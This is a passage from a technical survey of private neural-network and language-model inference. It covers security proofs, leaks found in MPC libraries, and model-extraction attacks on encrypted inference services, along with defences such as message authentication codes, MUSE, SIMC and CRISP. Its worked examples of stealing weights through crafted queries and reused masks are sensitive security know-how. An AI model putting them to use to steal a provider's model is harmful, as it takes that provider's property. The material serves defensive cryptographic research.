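For example, ReLU with modulus 100 treats 0 to 49 as positive and 50 to 99 as negative. The servers look up x̂ rather than x, so the intervals must shift with the mask. A mask of 62 moves the positive numbers to 62–99 and 0–11 and the negative numbers to 12–61, making three intervals. A mask of 0 or 50 gives only two. A server that received a shorter key could tell that the mask was 0 or 50, and x̂ would then leave two candidates for x instead of a hundred. Ma and colleagues add a dummy interval in these cases so that all keys have the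 same length.

Their functionality is an unusual trusted party because it draws the mask itself, announces x̂ to both servers and hands out shares of the result. The simulator gets one server's input and output shares and the two kinds of leakage. The detailed proof covers one operation, and security for the whole model follows by composition. The proof also assumes a "conceptual dealer" who honestly hands out masks and keys in advance. An actual deployment has to find someone to do this.

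### What a proof does not cover

An attacker may observe more than the messages in a view. Zhu and colleagues exclude side channels, hardware whose behaviour depends on the data, collusion and malicious parties. A server that satisfies the theorem can still leak information about its inputs if its processor runs measurably longer on some of them.

The parameters can also be wrong. A definition with a security parameter λ describes what happens as λ grows, but a deployed system has one fixed key size. For 128-bit security, the standard that Zhu and colleagues follow allows a ciphertext modulus of at most 881 bits at one common setting of CKKS. Their configuration for 256 tokens uses 880 bits. If an engineer added one more 40-bit level and changed nothing else, the program would still return correct answers and the proof would be unchanged, but the encryption would no longer meet the standard.

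The largest gap may be between the protocol on paper and the code. In *Is MPC Secure?*, Lin, Du and colleagues tested 29 implementations of basic operations on shared numbers, such as multiplication and comparison with zero. The implementations came from three widely used software frameworks: TF-Encrypted, MP-SPDZ and Facebook's CrypTen. Twelve leaked data, seven in CrypTen, four in TF-Encrypted and one in MP-SPDZ. Lin and colleagues report that all twelve are confirmed. Two have received CVE identifiers, the usual catalogue numbers for security flaws.

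Their tool, MPCGuard, turns the simulation definition into an experiment. It picks two secrets that differ as much as possible, runs the code 2,000 times on each, and records everything that one corrupted party sees, along with what that party would get from a trusted party. Then it trains one neural network on each set of records to guess which secret was used. If the network trained on what the corrupted party actually saw is more accurate than the other by more than ten percentage points on 800 test cases, MPCGuard reports a leak. The authors estimate that the probability of chance alone triggering a report is about 0.003%.

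In one CrypTen routine, the programmers left out a random mask, which could let one party learn a secret. Three parties hold the secret in three shares, and each party has two of them. Say the secret is 7, with shares 62, 30 and 15 modulo 100. The first party holds 62 and 30, and the second holds 30 and 15. The parties multiply the secret by a number whose three shares are all 1, and the first party happens to know those shares. The second party computes 30 + 30 + 15 = 75 and should add a random mask before sending the result to the first party. In CrypTen, it sent 75 unmasked. The first party can then subtract 60 to get the missing share, 15, and add the three shares to recover the secret. The three parties' masks cancel out in the final product, so the code gives correct results without them, and an ordinary test would not detect the omission.

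CrypTen's two-party multiplication uses random numbers that a trusted outsider, or a separate secure protocol, should prepare in advance. The code let the first party prepare them alone, so that party knew the masks meant to hide the other party's data. In TF-Encrypted, one variable had a signed type where it needed an unsigned one, so for certain settings the random number generator returned fixed values and some bits of the input leaked.

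The MP-SPDZ flaw was in the published design, which the code followed. The operation drops the last digits of a shared number and rounds at random, so that 37 should become 4 with a probability of 70% and 3 otherwise. As a shortcut, each party truncates its own share. If the shares are 62 and 75, the first party gets 6. The second negates 75 to 25, shortens it to 2 and negates it back to 98, and 6 + 98 gives 4 modulo 100. If the first party already knows that the number is 37, it can work out the other share, repeat this calculation and learn that the rounding went up. A trusted party would not have revealed the direction of the rounding. As in the coin problem, the leak shows only when one compares a party's view with the other party's output. The developers kept the shortcut because it is fast, and added a warning.

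A clean result from MPCGuard doesn't show that code is secure. MPCGuard tests only single operations with one semi-honest party. When Lin and colleagues padded the views with random numbers to ten times their length, to imitate more complex protocols, it found only seven of the twelve leaks. It also has trouble with weak random number generators, whose output a neural network can't distinguish from random but a cryptanalyst can. The definition requires that every efficient algorithm fail to tell real views from fake ones, and an experiment can only try a few algorithms. MPCGuard's network is built for arithmetic that wraps around, and on the same data a standard deep network and a recurrent one found none of the twelve leaks.

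## What repeated queries and long sessions reveal

Even if the proof is correct and the code matches it, the hospital receives a score for every patient it submits, and the definition allows it to submit thousands. After q queries, it has the same q scores that the trusted party would have given it. Composition guarantees that q runs of a secure protocol reveal nothing beyond those q inputs and their scores, but it does not limit how much the scores themselves reveal. If the scores determine the weights, the hospital can compute the weights, and the protocol still meets the definition of security.

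The hospital breaks no rule in doing this. A semi-honest party follows the protocol, and the protocol lets it choose its own input. (A client that deviates from the protocol can extract a model much faster, but the attacks below don't need to.)

### A linear model in five queries

Suppose a model multiplies each of four biomarkers by a secret weight, then adds the products and a secret constant, the bias. The hospital first submits a file of four zeros and gets back the bias, say −2. It then submits (1, 0, 0, 0). If the score is −1.2, the first weight is the difference, 0.8. Three more files, each with the 1 in a different position, give the other three weights.

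In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, Narasimhan (2026) ran this attack on a model that scored CKKS ciphertexts. The five queries recovered the weights and bias to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, about as precise as the encryption scheme allows, even though the laboratory never saw a query or sent a weight.

A provider that could read its queries might notice that no real patient has four zeros, but encryption prevents this. The hospital can also solve for the five unknowns using only ordinary patients' data. Five patients give five linear equations, which have a single solution unless one equation follows from the others.

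A non-linear score adds little protection. A logistic model passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, but the hospital can invert the curve to recover the sum. A probability of 0.88, for example, corresponds to a sum of about 2, so each query still gives the hospital a linear equation. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used this kind of equation-solving long before anyone tried it on encrypted inference.

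Homomorphic systems that square numbers instead of applying ReLU have a related weakness. A network with one hidden squaring layer is a quadratic polynomial in its inputs, however many neurons it has. With four inputs, the polynomial has 15 coefficients, so the hospital can copy the network exactly with 15 well-chosen queries. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard image of a digit, the hospital needs 308,505 queries. Each further squaring layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so the method soon becomes impractical.

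### Networks with ReLU

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate until some neuron's input crosses zero. At that point the neuron switches on or off and the rate jumps, which reveals that neuron's weights.

Suppose the laboratory's first matrix again has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −4), and the network outputs the first neuron's result plus three times the second's. The hospital fixes the first input at 4, varies the second, and finds a kink at (4, 1), where the output is 9. It then takes steps of 0.1 in opposite directions from this point and adds the two outputs. If the output were linear there, the sum would be 18.

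| Step | Two outputs | Excess over 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First input only | 9.5 and 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Second input only | 9.1 and 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Both inputs together | 9.3 and 9.6 | 0.9 |

The first neuron stays on throughout and contributes nothing to the excess, so the other neuron's weights must be in the ratio 1 to 4. They have opposite signs, because with equal signs the last excess would be 1.5. The hospital now knows that the weights are (1, −4), up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, since doubling a neuron's weights and halving the weight on its output leaves the function unchanged. Finding the factor's sign takes extra work. Once the hospital knows a whole layer, it can compute that layer's output and attack the next layer in the same way.

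*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) turned this idea into a practical attack. The attack extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵. It assumes the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real-valued input and sees the exact output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

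Carlini and colleagues listed secure inference among the settings their attack covers. They criticized researchers in that field for tending to assume, without saying so, that a model's answers reveal little in total and that nobody could easily reconstruct the model from them. They compared a model to a cipher whose key is the weights. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. People design neural networks to be accurate, so it would be surprising if the networks also happened to withstand such an attacker.

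The 2020 attack needed exponential time to find the signs, an obstacle researchers removed in 2024. By 2026 they had extracted trained deep networks end to end from raw outputs. Others extended the attack to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture, because the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals it.

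### Language models

Most of these attacks rely on the kinks of ReLU. Language models generally use smooth functions instead, but their outputs can reveal the last layer. This layer turns a hidden state of perhaps 2,048 numbers into a score for each of about 32,000 tokens. In a tiny model with two hidden numbers and three tokens, the last matrix might have the rows (2, 1), (1, −4) and (3, −3). The third token's score is then always the sum of the other two, whatever the prompt. A client that collects full lists of scores can find such relations, determine the hidden dimension, and recover the last matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates in the hidden state.

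*From Models to Services* (2026) describes an attack, published in 2024, that used log-probabilities to recover only the last layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20. The attackers estimated that attacking gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this kind of theft from copying a model's behaviour, in which the attacker trains a cheaper model on the answers. Earlier work had copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on particular tasks this way. Liu and Moitra, cited in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), showed theoretically that queries suffice to steal any low-rank language model, under a particular mathematical model. None of this work extracts all the weights of a large language model from its answers.

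### What a provider can do about it

Returning only the most likely label, without scores, does not stop a client from extracting the model's weights, although researchers regarded it as a defence for some years. The client can still search for inputs where two labels tie. These inputs form a boundary that is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, which makes it bend. By measuring the boundary on both sides of enough bends, the client can work out the neuron's weights.

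Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out such an attack from start to finish on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. The networks are tiny by commercial standards.

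In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic image network, to within about 10⁻¹¹ per weight. They used 2.1 billion label queries, about thirteen times as many as an earlier attack that used raw outputs.

Private inference is slow enough to hinder attacks that need many queries. At the 2.26 seconds per inference that Xia and colleagues reported for CryptPEFT, the three million queries of 2020 would take eleven weeks if run one after another, and 2.1 billion would take about 150 years. A client can shorten this by running queries in parallel, and faster protocols would shorten it further. For now, though, the slowness probably protects a network like LeNet-5 better than hiding the scores does.

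Rounding the output is a milder measure. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, found that rounding to steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ stopped the 2020 attack, which relies on very small differences in the output. They then wrote an attack that moves the input a long way through a region where the network is linear and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. It succeeded in five of six trials with rounding steps of 8 × 10⁻⁶, but in only one of six with rounding steps of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

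The coarser rounding changes the output by only about five parts in a million, but it may not be a reliable defence. In a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the attack succeeded even with rounding steps of 8 × 10⁻³. Noman and colleagues count a copy as useful if its average error is less than half the average size of the output, which is a lenient standard. Fixed-point arithmetic and CKKS also limit output precision, but there is no reason to treat that as a stronger defence than deliberate rounding.

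A client can reduce random noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers, but this doesn't work against rounding. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 10,000 answers makes it 100 times smaller. Narasimhan therefore suggests combining noise with a limit on queries. For language models, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the scores to conceal the hidden dimension.

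A query limit works well against attacks that need millions of queries. To protect the linear model, however, the limit must be below five, and clients may pool their answers. Ordinary providers can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns, one of the defences described in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), but input privacy prevents this in private inference. The limit must also be tight to stop behavioural copying, since Wei and colleagues made a fairly accurate copy of Gecko with 6,400 queries.

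*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposes a defence that changes the model itself, by training neurons to have similar weights so that they should switch at the same time and blur each other's kinks. Existing attacks did not succeed against this defence within a 48-hour limit.

In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed why in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. Neurons with similar weights can still switch at different inputs. The attacks had measured the kinks correctly but grouped measurements from different neurons together because some of their weights matched. Comparing all the weights at once, along with the biases, raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% on all six networks tested.

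The security definition does not cover model extraction, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the laboratory's weights stay secret. The laboratory also needs an argument that its model is hard to recover from the answers it will sell. That argument fails for a linear model. For small ReLU networks, it now depends on query limits and slow protocols. For a large language model, it is plausible for most of the weights, but only because nobody has found an attack.

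### Outputs that include the intermediate values

Some protocols give the client far more than the final output. The shuffling designs for transformers reveal the inputs of every linear layer in random order, so their functionality returns these shuffled inputs as well.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* describes an attack that works without guessing the shuffled order. The defense's designers had argued that nobody could guess it, since a list of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ arrangements. Suppose one query reveals (0.310, −1.200, 0.740), and a nearly identical one reveals (0.741, 0.309, −1.201). Matching each number to its closest counterpart puts the second list in the same order as the first. The client still doesn't know how the first list was shuffled, but weights recovered in a consistently shuffled order compute the same function.

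The client therefore needs queries that differ only slightly. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so the client can't make such a small change to the prompt itself. Instead, the attack exploits truncation, which drops extra digits after a multiplication. Common truncation protocols introduce a random error in the last bit, around 2⁻¹⁸ at the default precision of one widely used framework. A client that follows the protocol exactly can submit the same prompt repeatedly and get slightly different values each time.

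With enough matched lists, the client knows the inputs and outputs of each linear layer and can solve for the weights. In principle, it needs as many queries as the widest layer has inputs. Because the lists are so similar, the equations are sensitive to numerical error, so the attackers used 16 times that number, or 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They mismatched fewer than 2% of the values, and the recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm.

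When the layers are put together, these errors raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 31.8 to 44.5 for the stolen Pythia-70m and from 21.1 to 47.9 for the stolen GPT-2. At most six minutes of further training brought it down to 32.4 and 21.2. The attackers report that accuracy falls as models grow, and they did not test large ones.

They estimate the cost at less than a dollar per model, assuming one-word replies at ordinary commercial API prices. An encrypted service would presumably charge more. Even so, a model with 70 million parameters took about a hundredth of the queries that Carlini and colleagues needed for one with 100,000, because each query revealed something about every layer.

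### A session with memory

Generating a reply takes one query per token, and the queries are connected through the KV cache. The functionality then needs a memory. Let s₀ be an empty cache. On the i-th call, the client supplies new tokens uᵢ, and the functionality computes

(yᵢ, sᵢ) = G_W(uᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

It gives yᵢ to the client and nothing to the server. It keeps sᵢ for the next call. G_W is one step of the language model, and yᵢ is the output the client is entitled to receive at each step.

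The weights and the tokens so far determine the cache. A session therefore gives the client the same information as separate queries on ever longer prompts, so the cache adds no leakage in the ideal world. In a real run, the server usually also sees the number of steps. However, the simulator must simulate the messages of the whole session together. A protocol whose turns can each be simulated separately can still fail this requirement, for example if it uses the same mask to hide values from two turns.

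Neither party may hold the cache in readable form. In the interactive design, the two parties hold shares of it, and in the homomorphic design, the server stores it encrypted under the client's key. If the server could read the first layer's attention keys, it could compute the key each of the 32,000 tokens would produce at a given position and recover the prompt by matching them against the cache. If the client could read the attention keys and knew its token embeddings, it would have linear equations for the weights.

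The client can learn far more about the model if yᵢ is the full distribution than if it is a single token. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information, while the full distribution contains 32,000 probabilities. If the model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a little over 2,048 sufficiently varied distributions are enough for the attack on the last layer, and a few long conversations would supply them. To return only the token, the protocol must choose it internally, using randomness that neither party controls.

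### Checking draft tokens in private

In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) give distributions to the client and use them to speed up decoding. The client drafts several tokens with a small public model, and the private model checks them all in one secure step. This saves time because, in their tests, a secure step on eight tokens took only 1.2 times as long as a step on one. Decoding was 2.1 to 6 times faster as a result.

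Let q be a drafted token's probability under the public model and p its probability under the private one. The client draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the protocol rejects the token if r·q ≥ p. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, it accepts the token 60% of the time. At the first rejection, the client receives the private model's whole distribution for that position and draws a replacement in a way that corrects for the draft. The resulting text follows the private model's distribution exactly.

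Li and colleagues argue that the server receives no messages outside the underlying cryptographic protocols, which hide the client's data. To assess what the client learns, they compare the scheme with standard decoding, in which the client sees the private model's distribution at every position. The scheme gives the client one of those distributions and a list of decisions on whether to accept each token, which the client could have computed itself from p, q and r.

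The claim that the client learns less than it would from standard decoding holds if standard decoding returns full distributions. Li and colleagues also compare their scheme with services that return only the five most likely tokens. The claim is doubtful there, because a rejection gives the client all 32,000 probabilities. If standard decoding returned only the chosen token, the scheme would clearly reveal more.

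A smaller gap is that the algorithm shows the client the decisions for all the drafted tokens, including those after the first rejection. An ordinary session's outputs don't determine these later decisions, because they concern continuations of a rejected token, which such a session would not normally explore. The extra information is at most a few bits per step, and the protocol could avoid it by revealing only the position of the first rejection. The protocol must also remove the entries for rejected tokens from the cache, and if the server does this openly, it learns how predictable the reply was.

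Li and colleagues train the public model on the private model's outputs to get more of its drafts accepted. This takes about a million tokens, which they price at $10. On a database-query task, the training raised the acceptance rate of a 160-million-parameter model drafting for Vicuna-7B from 30% to 59%. They consider the training harmless because it uses only outputs the client is allowed to see, but it still copies the private model's behaviour on a small scale, with the provider's permission.

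### Why every query needs fresh randomness

The checking protocol contains a shortcut that is safe only because the client uses it once. The client must obtain the server's share for the drafted token without revealing which token that is. The server subtracts the same random number from its shares for all 32,000 tokens, and the client fetches one entry by oblivious transfer. One masked entry alone is random, but Li and colleagues point out that a client that fetched two could subtract them and learn the difference between the two shares, as with a reused mask in FuseFSS.

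Reusing a mask across queries can also expose the weights. In the one-layer protocol, the hospital submitted (3, 5) and received (73, 28), which is Wx plus the laboratory's mask (62, 45). Suppose it then submits (4, 5) and the laboratory reuses the mask. The true result is (13, −16), so the hospital receives (75, 29). It subtracts the first answer from the second and gets (2, 1), the first column of the secret matrix. A third query, (3, 6), with the same mask gives the second column.

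Each answer alone is still perfectly random, so a proof that covers one query remains valid. Composition fails because it requires independent randomness in every run. Garbled circuits also need independent randomness in every run, because a client that evaluates one circuit on two different inputs gets both keys for some wires and can decrypt table entries it should never see.

Designers often prepare randomness in advance to make the online phase faster, which tempts them to reuse it. Preparing it in advance is safe if the parties use each item once and then delete it. However, a server that crashes and restores an old backup may issue the same masks again.

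Mixing old masks to make new ones does not solve the problem. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies systems that run a provider's model on a user's device. A protected area of the processor masks the data and leaves the heavy multiplication to an untrusted graphics chip. To remove a mask m, the protected area needs the product of m and the weight matrix, but computing this product for every new mask would repeat the work it offloads. Some systems therefore store a few masks with their products and combine them with fresh random coefficients to make new masks.

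The combinations used as masks look random but span too few dimensions. For example, if every mask is a multiple of (1, 3), subtracting the second masked number from three times the first cancels the mask. An attacker can find such a pattern by submitting the same input repeatedly and subtracting the masked results, which leaves only differences between masks. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes.

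## Clients that break the protocol to extract the model

A client can learn a lot about the weights by choosing its inputs well, even if it follows the protocol. If it breaks the protocol, it can recover them exactly with far fewer queries. The hospital in the first example had this opportunity, because the laboratory couldn't tell that it had encrypted 26 instead of its share, 21.

### Security against a cheating client

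The semi-honest definition gives the simulator the client's input x. That makes no sense for a cheating client, which may have (3, 5) in its files and encrypt (4, 9). The malicious definition starts from the client's behaviour instead. For every efficient algorithm A that controls the client, there must be an efficient simulator that does the following without knowing the weights W:

1. It runs A and works out from A's messages the effective input x′, which is the input that A has in effect supplied.
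2. It sends x′ to the trusted party and receives f_W(x′).
3. It uses this answer to complete a fake run for A. It may also tell the trusted party to abort, in which case the server ends with "abort" instead of finishing normally.

Let real_A(x, W) be A's output in a real run together with the server's final state, and let ideal_Sim(x, W) be the same pair when the simulator deals with the trusted party. The protocol is secure against malicious clients if, for all x and W,

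real_A(x, W) ≈ ideal_Sim(x, W)

Step 1 is difficult because A encrypts its input, so protocols often require the client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the plaintext. A simulator can recover the plaintext from this proof using techniques that a real server can't use, such as rewinding the client.

The definition has to allow aborts, because no protocol can stop a client from disconnecting, and a server that detects cheating must be able to stop. But an abort must not reveal anything about the weights. In a selective-failure attack, for example, a client could alter a message so that the run fails only if a certain weight is zero. A failure would then reveal that the weight is zero. The definition rules this out because the simulator must decide whether to abort without knowing the weights.

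The definition also lets the client submit any input, since the trusted party can't check whether (4, 9) is a real patient. A client can therefore still extract the model through honest queries, or search for inputs that fool it. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) consider a user who alters a photograph until an encrypted face-recognition system accepts it as the administrator's. Their attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than earlier attacks of this kind. They call the client malicious, but it only chooses inputs, so a protocol that meets the malicious definition can still be open to the attack. Their defence adds noise to the network's last layers, which cuts the attack's success rate by about 92%.

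If the hospital encrypts 26 instead of 21, the laboratory computes the second layer on (16, 0). A patient with inputs (4, 8) would have produced the same values, but a simulator that doesn't know the weights can't find those inputs. If the hospital encrypts 9, the second layer receives −1, which no patient can produce because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The protocol therefore fails the definition of malicious security.

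### Switching the ReLUs off

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses this weakness to extract the model. It works on protocols that leave the client and server with shares after every layer, including those of Juvekar and colleagues and Rathee and colleagues.

ReLU makes extraction by honest queries laborious because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the whole network would be linear. A malicious client can disable a ReLU by adding a large number to its share of the input, so that the value is positive and passes through unchanged, and subtracting the number afterwards. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) also have the client subtract a large number so that ReLU outputs zero. The client can then add whatever value it wants the next layer to receive.

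Suppose the laboratory's first matrix again has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −4), and the score is the first neuron's result plus three times the second's. The hospital knows the architecture but none of the six weights.

The client starts with the last layer. It submits (0, 0), so both neurons output 0, and adds 1 to its share of the first neuron's output. The score is then 1, which is the first output weight. Doing the same with the second neuron gives the second output weight, 3.

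For the first layer, the hospital submits (0, 1), so the neurons' inputs are the matrix's second column, (1, −4). The laboratory keeps the shares (38, 55), and the hospital decrypts (63, 41). To read the −4, it proceeds as follows:

1. It enters 43 and 61 into the ReLU step instead of 63 and 41. The neurons' inputs become 43 + 38 = 81, which stands for −19, and 61 + 55, which wraps to 16.
2. ReLU turns these into 0 and 16. If the laboratory's new shares are (90, 20), the hospital receives (10, 96).
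3. The hospital subtracts 20 from its second share and encrypts (10, 76). The laboratory adds its own shares and gets ciphertexts of 0 and 96, which stands for −4.
4. The second layer computes 0 + 3·(−4) = −12. The hospital divides by 3, which it already knows, and gets −4.

The full attack takes six queries:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
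| (0, 0) | output raised to 1 | output left at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | output left at 0 | output raised to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | passed | silenced | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | silenced | passed | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | passed | silenced | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | silenced | passed | −12 | −4 |

The hospital never learns the intermediate values, but it doesn't need them to extract the model. The laboratory sees only ciphertexts, and oblivious transfer hides which garbled-circuit keys the hospital asked for.

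In a deeper network, the client can work backwards from the last layer. It disables the ReLUs after the layer it is attacking and silences enough neurons to make the remaining equations solvable. A classifier that returns a score for each category gives the client several equations per query. According to Chen and Fan, the attack takes 1/n queries per weight for n categories.

A client that follows the protocol can recover a ReLU neuron's weights only up to a scale factor. Here the hospital breaks the protocol by setting the next layer's input to exactly 1, which fixes the scale.

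Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack at the time, by Carlini and colleagues. In the slides for the same work, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain that the number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not the depth. They describe the networks they tested only as 100 times deeper, with 60 times the parameters. Chen and Fan compare the two attacks and list maximum depths of ten and four layers, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 100.

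### Extraction when the server returns only a label

The MUSE attack needs the scores, but Chen and Fan's attack works when the client sees only the most likely label. The client first finds a combination of input and shifts at which two labels tie, so that almost any further adjustment changes the label it sees.

Suppose a neuron's input is 11. The client subtracts a number s before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. With s = 10, the ReLU outputs 1, and adding 10 gives 11, so the tie remains. With s = 12, the ReLU outputs 0, and adding 12 gives 12, which breaks the tie. The client finds the 11 by narrowing the range for s. If the neuron's input is negative, the client adds increasingly large numbers until the ReLU's output is positive. To read a weight, the client sets all the layer's inputs to zero, which leaves only the neuron's bias, then sets one input to a known value and measures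 the change.

Chen and Fan tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. They needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter and recovered the weights with an average relative error of 0.004%. Extracting the whole network would take about 540 million queries, or 17 years at one per second, although a client can attack different layers in parallel. If the server returned scores for all 1,000 categories, extraction would take about 11,700 queries at the MUSE attack's rate. Hiding the scores therefore multiplies the number of queries by tens of thousands, which makes extraction much harder but does not guarantee that the model stays private. Chen and Fan note that shuffling the neurons makes extraction harder by only a constant factor.

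### Why defend against clients but trust the server

Lehmkuhl and colleagues propose client-malicious security, in which the client may do anything but the server is semi-honest. Srinivasan and colleagues justify the asymmetry by noting that there is one server but many clients, which have varied setups and incentives and can easily remain anonymous. Xue and colleagues add that cloud providers control access to their machines and would suffer serious harm if the public caught them cheating.

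The argument for assuming that clients may cheat is strong, because a single cheating client can steal the model. It holds even when the server knows who its clients are. A hospital with a signed contract has a reputation to lose, but that hardly deters it if cheating leaves no trace.

The server may also cheat, because its reputation deters only cheating that someone can detect. *SONNI* (2025) describes an attack in which a third-party server running a provider's model can pass the weights to a client by deviating slightly from the protocol, without the provider noticing. *VerifyML* (2022) assumes a malicious model holder and a semi-honest client, because its clients check a model for fairness and the model's owner has a motive to cheat.

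Speed is a better reason for the one-sided definition. MUSE, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' protocol, is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that defended against malicious clients.

### Tagging the client's shares

MUSE and its successors stop the attack by attaching a message authentication code (MAC) to every shared value. The MAC is the value multiplied by a secret key that only the server knows.

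Suppose the modulus is 101 and the laboratory's key is 7. For the value 11, the parties also share the tag 7·11 = 77. The laboratory's shares of the value and tag are 90 and 40, and the hospital's are 22 and 37. If the hospital changes its 22 to 27, the value becomes 16, so it must also raise its share of the tag by 7·5 = 35. It doesn't know the key, so it has about one chance in a hundred of guessing correctly. With a 44-bit prime as the modulus, the chance is about one in 18 trillion. The modulus should be prime because, with a modulus of 100 and an even key, the hospital could shift a value by 50 without having to change its share of the tag.

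The parties need correct tags for every layer. In a linear layer, the server multiplies both the value and the tag by the weights, which roughly doubles the work. After a ReLU, the parties need a new tag equal to the key times the output, and computing that product inside a garbled circuit takes many gates.

MUSE builds on Delphi, a semi-honest protocol from 2020 that does most of its cryptography before the client's input arrives. The client's shares are random numbers, so the parties can choose them in advance, and the client can fetch the matching garbled-circuit keys then too. With ordinary oblivious transfer, a malicious client could fetch the keys for a different number. MUSE instead uses conditional disclosure of secrets, a protocol that checks the client's share against its tag and releases the keys only if the two match. The client can then evaluate the circuit only on the share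 it committed to.

During the online phase, after the input arrives, MUSE is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. The overhead is larger in the preparation phase, where the team's slides report a 20-fold communication overhead. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that MUSE requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. The released code, mc2-project's *Muse*, is a prototype that lacks several components needed for full security.

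*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) makes the new tags more efficiently. A garbled circuit leaves the client with one of two random keys for each output bit, and SIMC uses these keys to deliver the tag. Suppose the output is 5, or 101 in binary, and the secret key is again 7. For the lowest bit, the laboratory draws the random number 30, then encrypts 30 under the circuit's key for 0 and 37 under its key for 1. It does the same for the other two bits with 8 and 51. The hospital can decrypt 37, 8 and 58, but it can't tell which of them include the extra 7. It computes 37 + 2·8 + 4·58 = 285, and the laboratory computes 30 + 2·8 + 4·51 = 250. The difference is 35, the tag for 5, so the two parties hold shares of the tag without any multiplication inside the circuit.

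With a 44-bit modulus and 128-bit keys, the published formulas give about 1.5 million bits of communication per ReLU for MUSE and 34,000 for SIMC, excluding the garbled gates. On MUSE's own benchmarks, SIMC sends 23 to 29 times less data and is up to 11.4 times faster. Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC even outperformed the best semi-honest system. The tags still add work to SIMC's linear layers.

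SIMC 2.0, by Xu and colleagues, speeds up both the ReLU and linear layers of SIMC. ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so SIMC 2.0 uses the garbled circuit only to determine the sign and a lighter protocol to do the multiplication. This shrinks the circuit by about two thirds. For linear layers, homomorphic schemes pack many numbers into one ciphertext, and combining them requires slow rotations. SIMC 2.0 performs many of these rotations on unencrypted shares instead. It is 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on standard image classifiers.

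### Tags in the imaginary part

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, the technique that FuseFSS uses. For each ReLU, the client and the server each send one message to reveal a masked number, then evaluate their keys on it locally. A second pair of keys produces the tag from the same masked number, so the tag needs no further communication. With 32-bit numbers, each ReLU takes 64 bits of communication.

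CKKS can encrypt complex numbers, so for linear layers CRISP puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. With the key 7, the value 11 becomes 11 + 77i. Multiplying by a weight of 3 gives 33 + 231i, and 231 is the correct tag for 33, so one multiplication updates both the value and the tag. At the end, the parties use random multipliers to combine all the tag checks into a single number. The server releases its share of the score only if this number is zero.

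On a seven-layer image classifier, CRISP used 136 MB of online communication and took 22.4 seconds, compared with 2,244 MB and 34.5 seconds for SIMC. Its accuracy was 81.56%, compared with 81.61% without encryption. Fang and colleagues don't compare CRISP's speed with that of SIMC 2.0, which has a larger reported speedup over SIMC, though on different networks.

They also identify a risk in combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits. The client could then link its keys to actual values across queries, learn each layer's inputs and outputs, and solve for the weights. The published protocol avoids this risk by garbling a new circuit each time.

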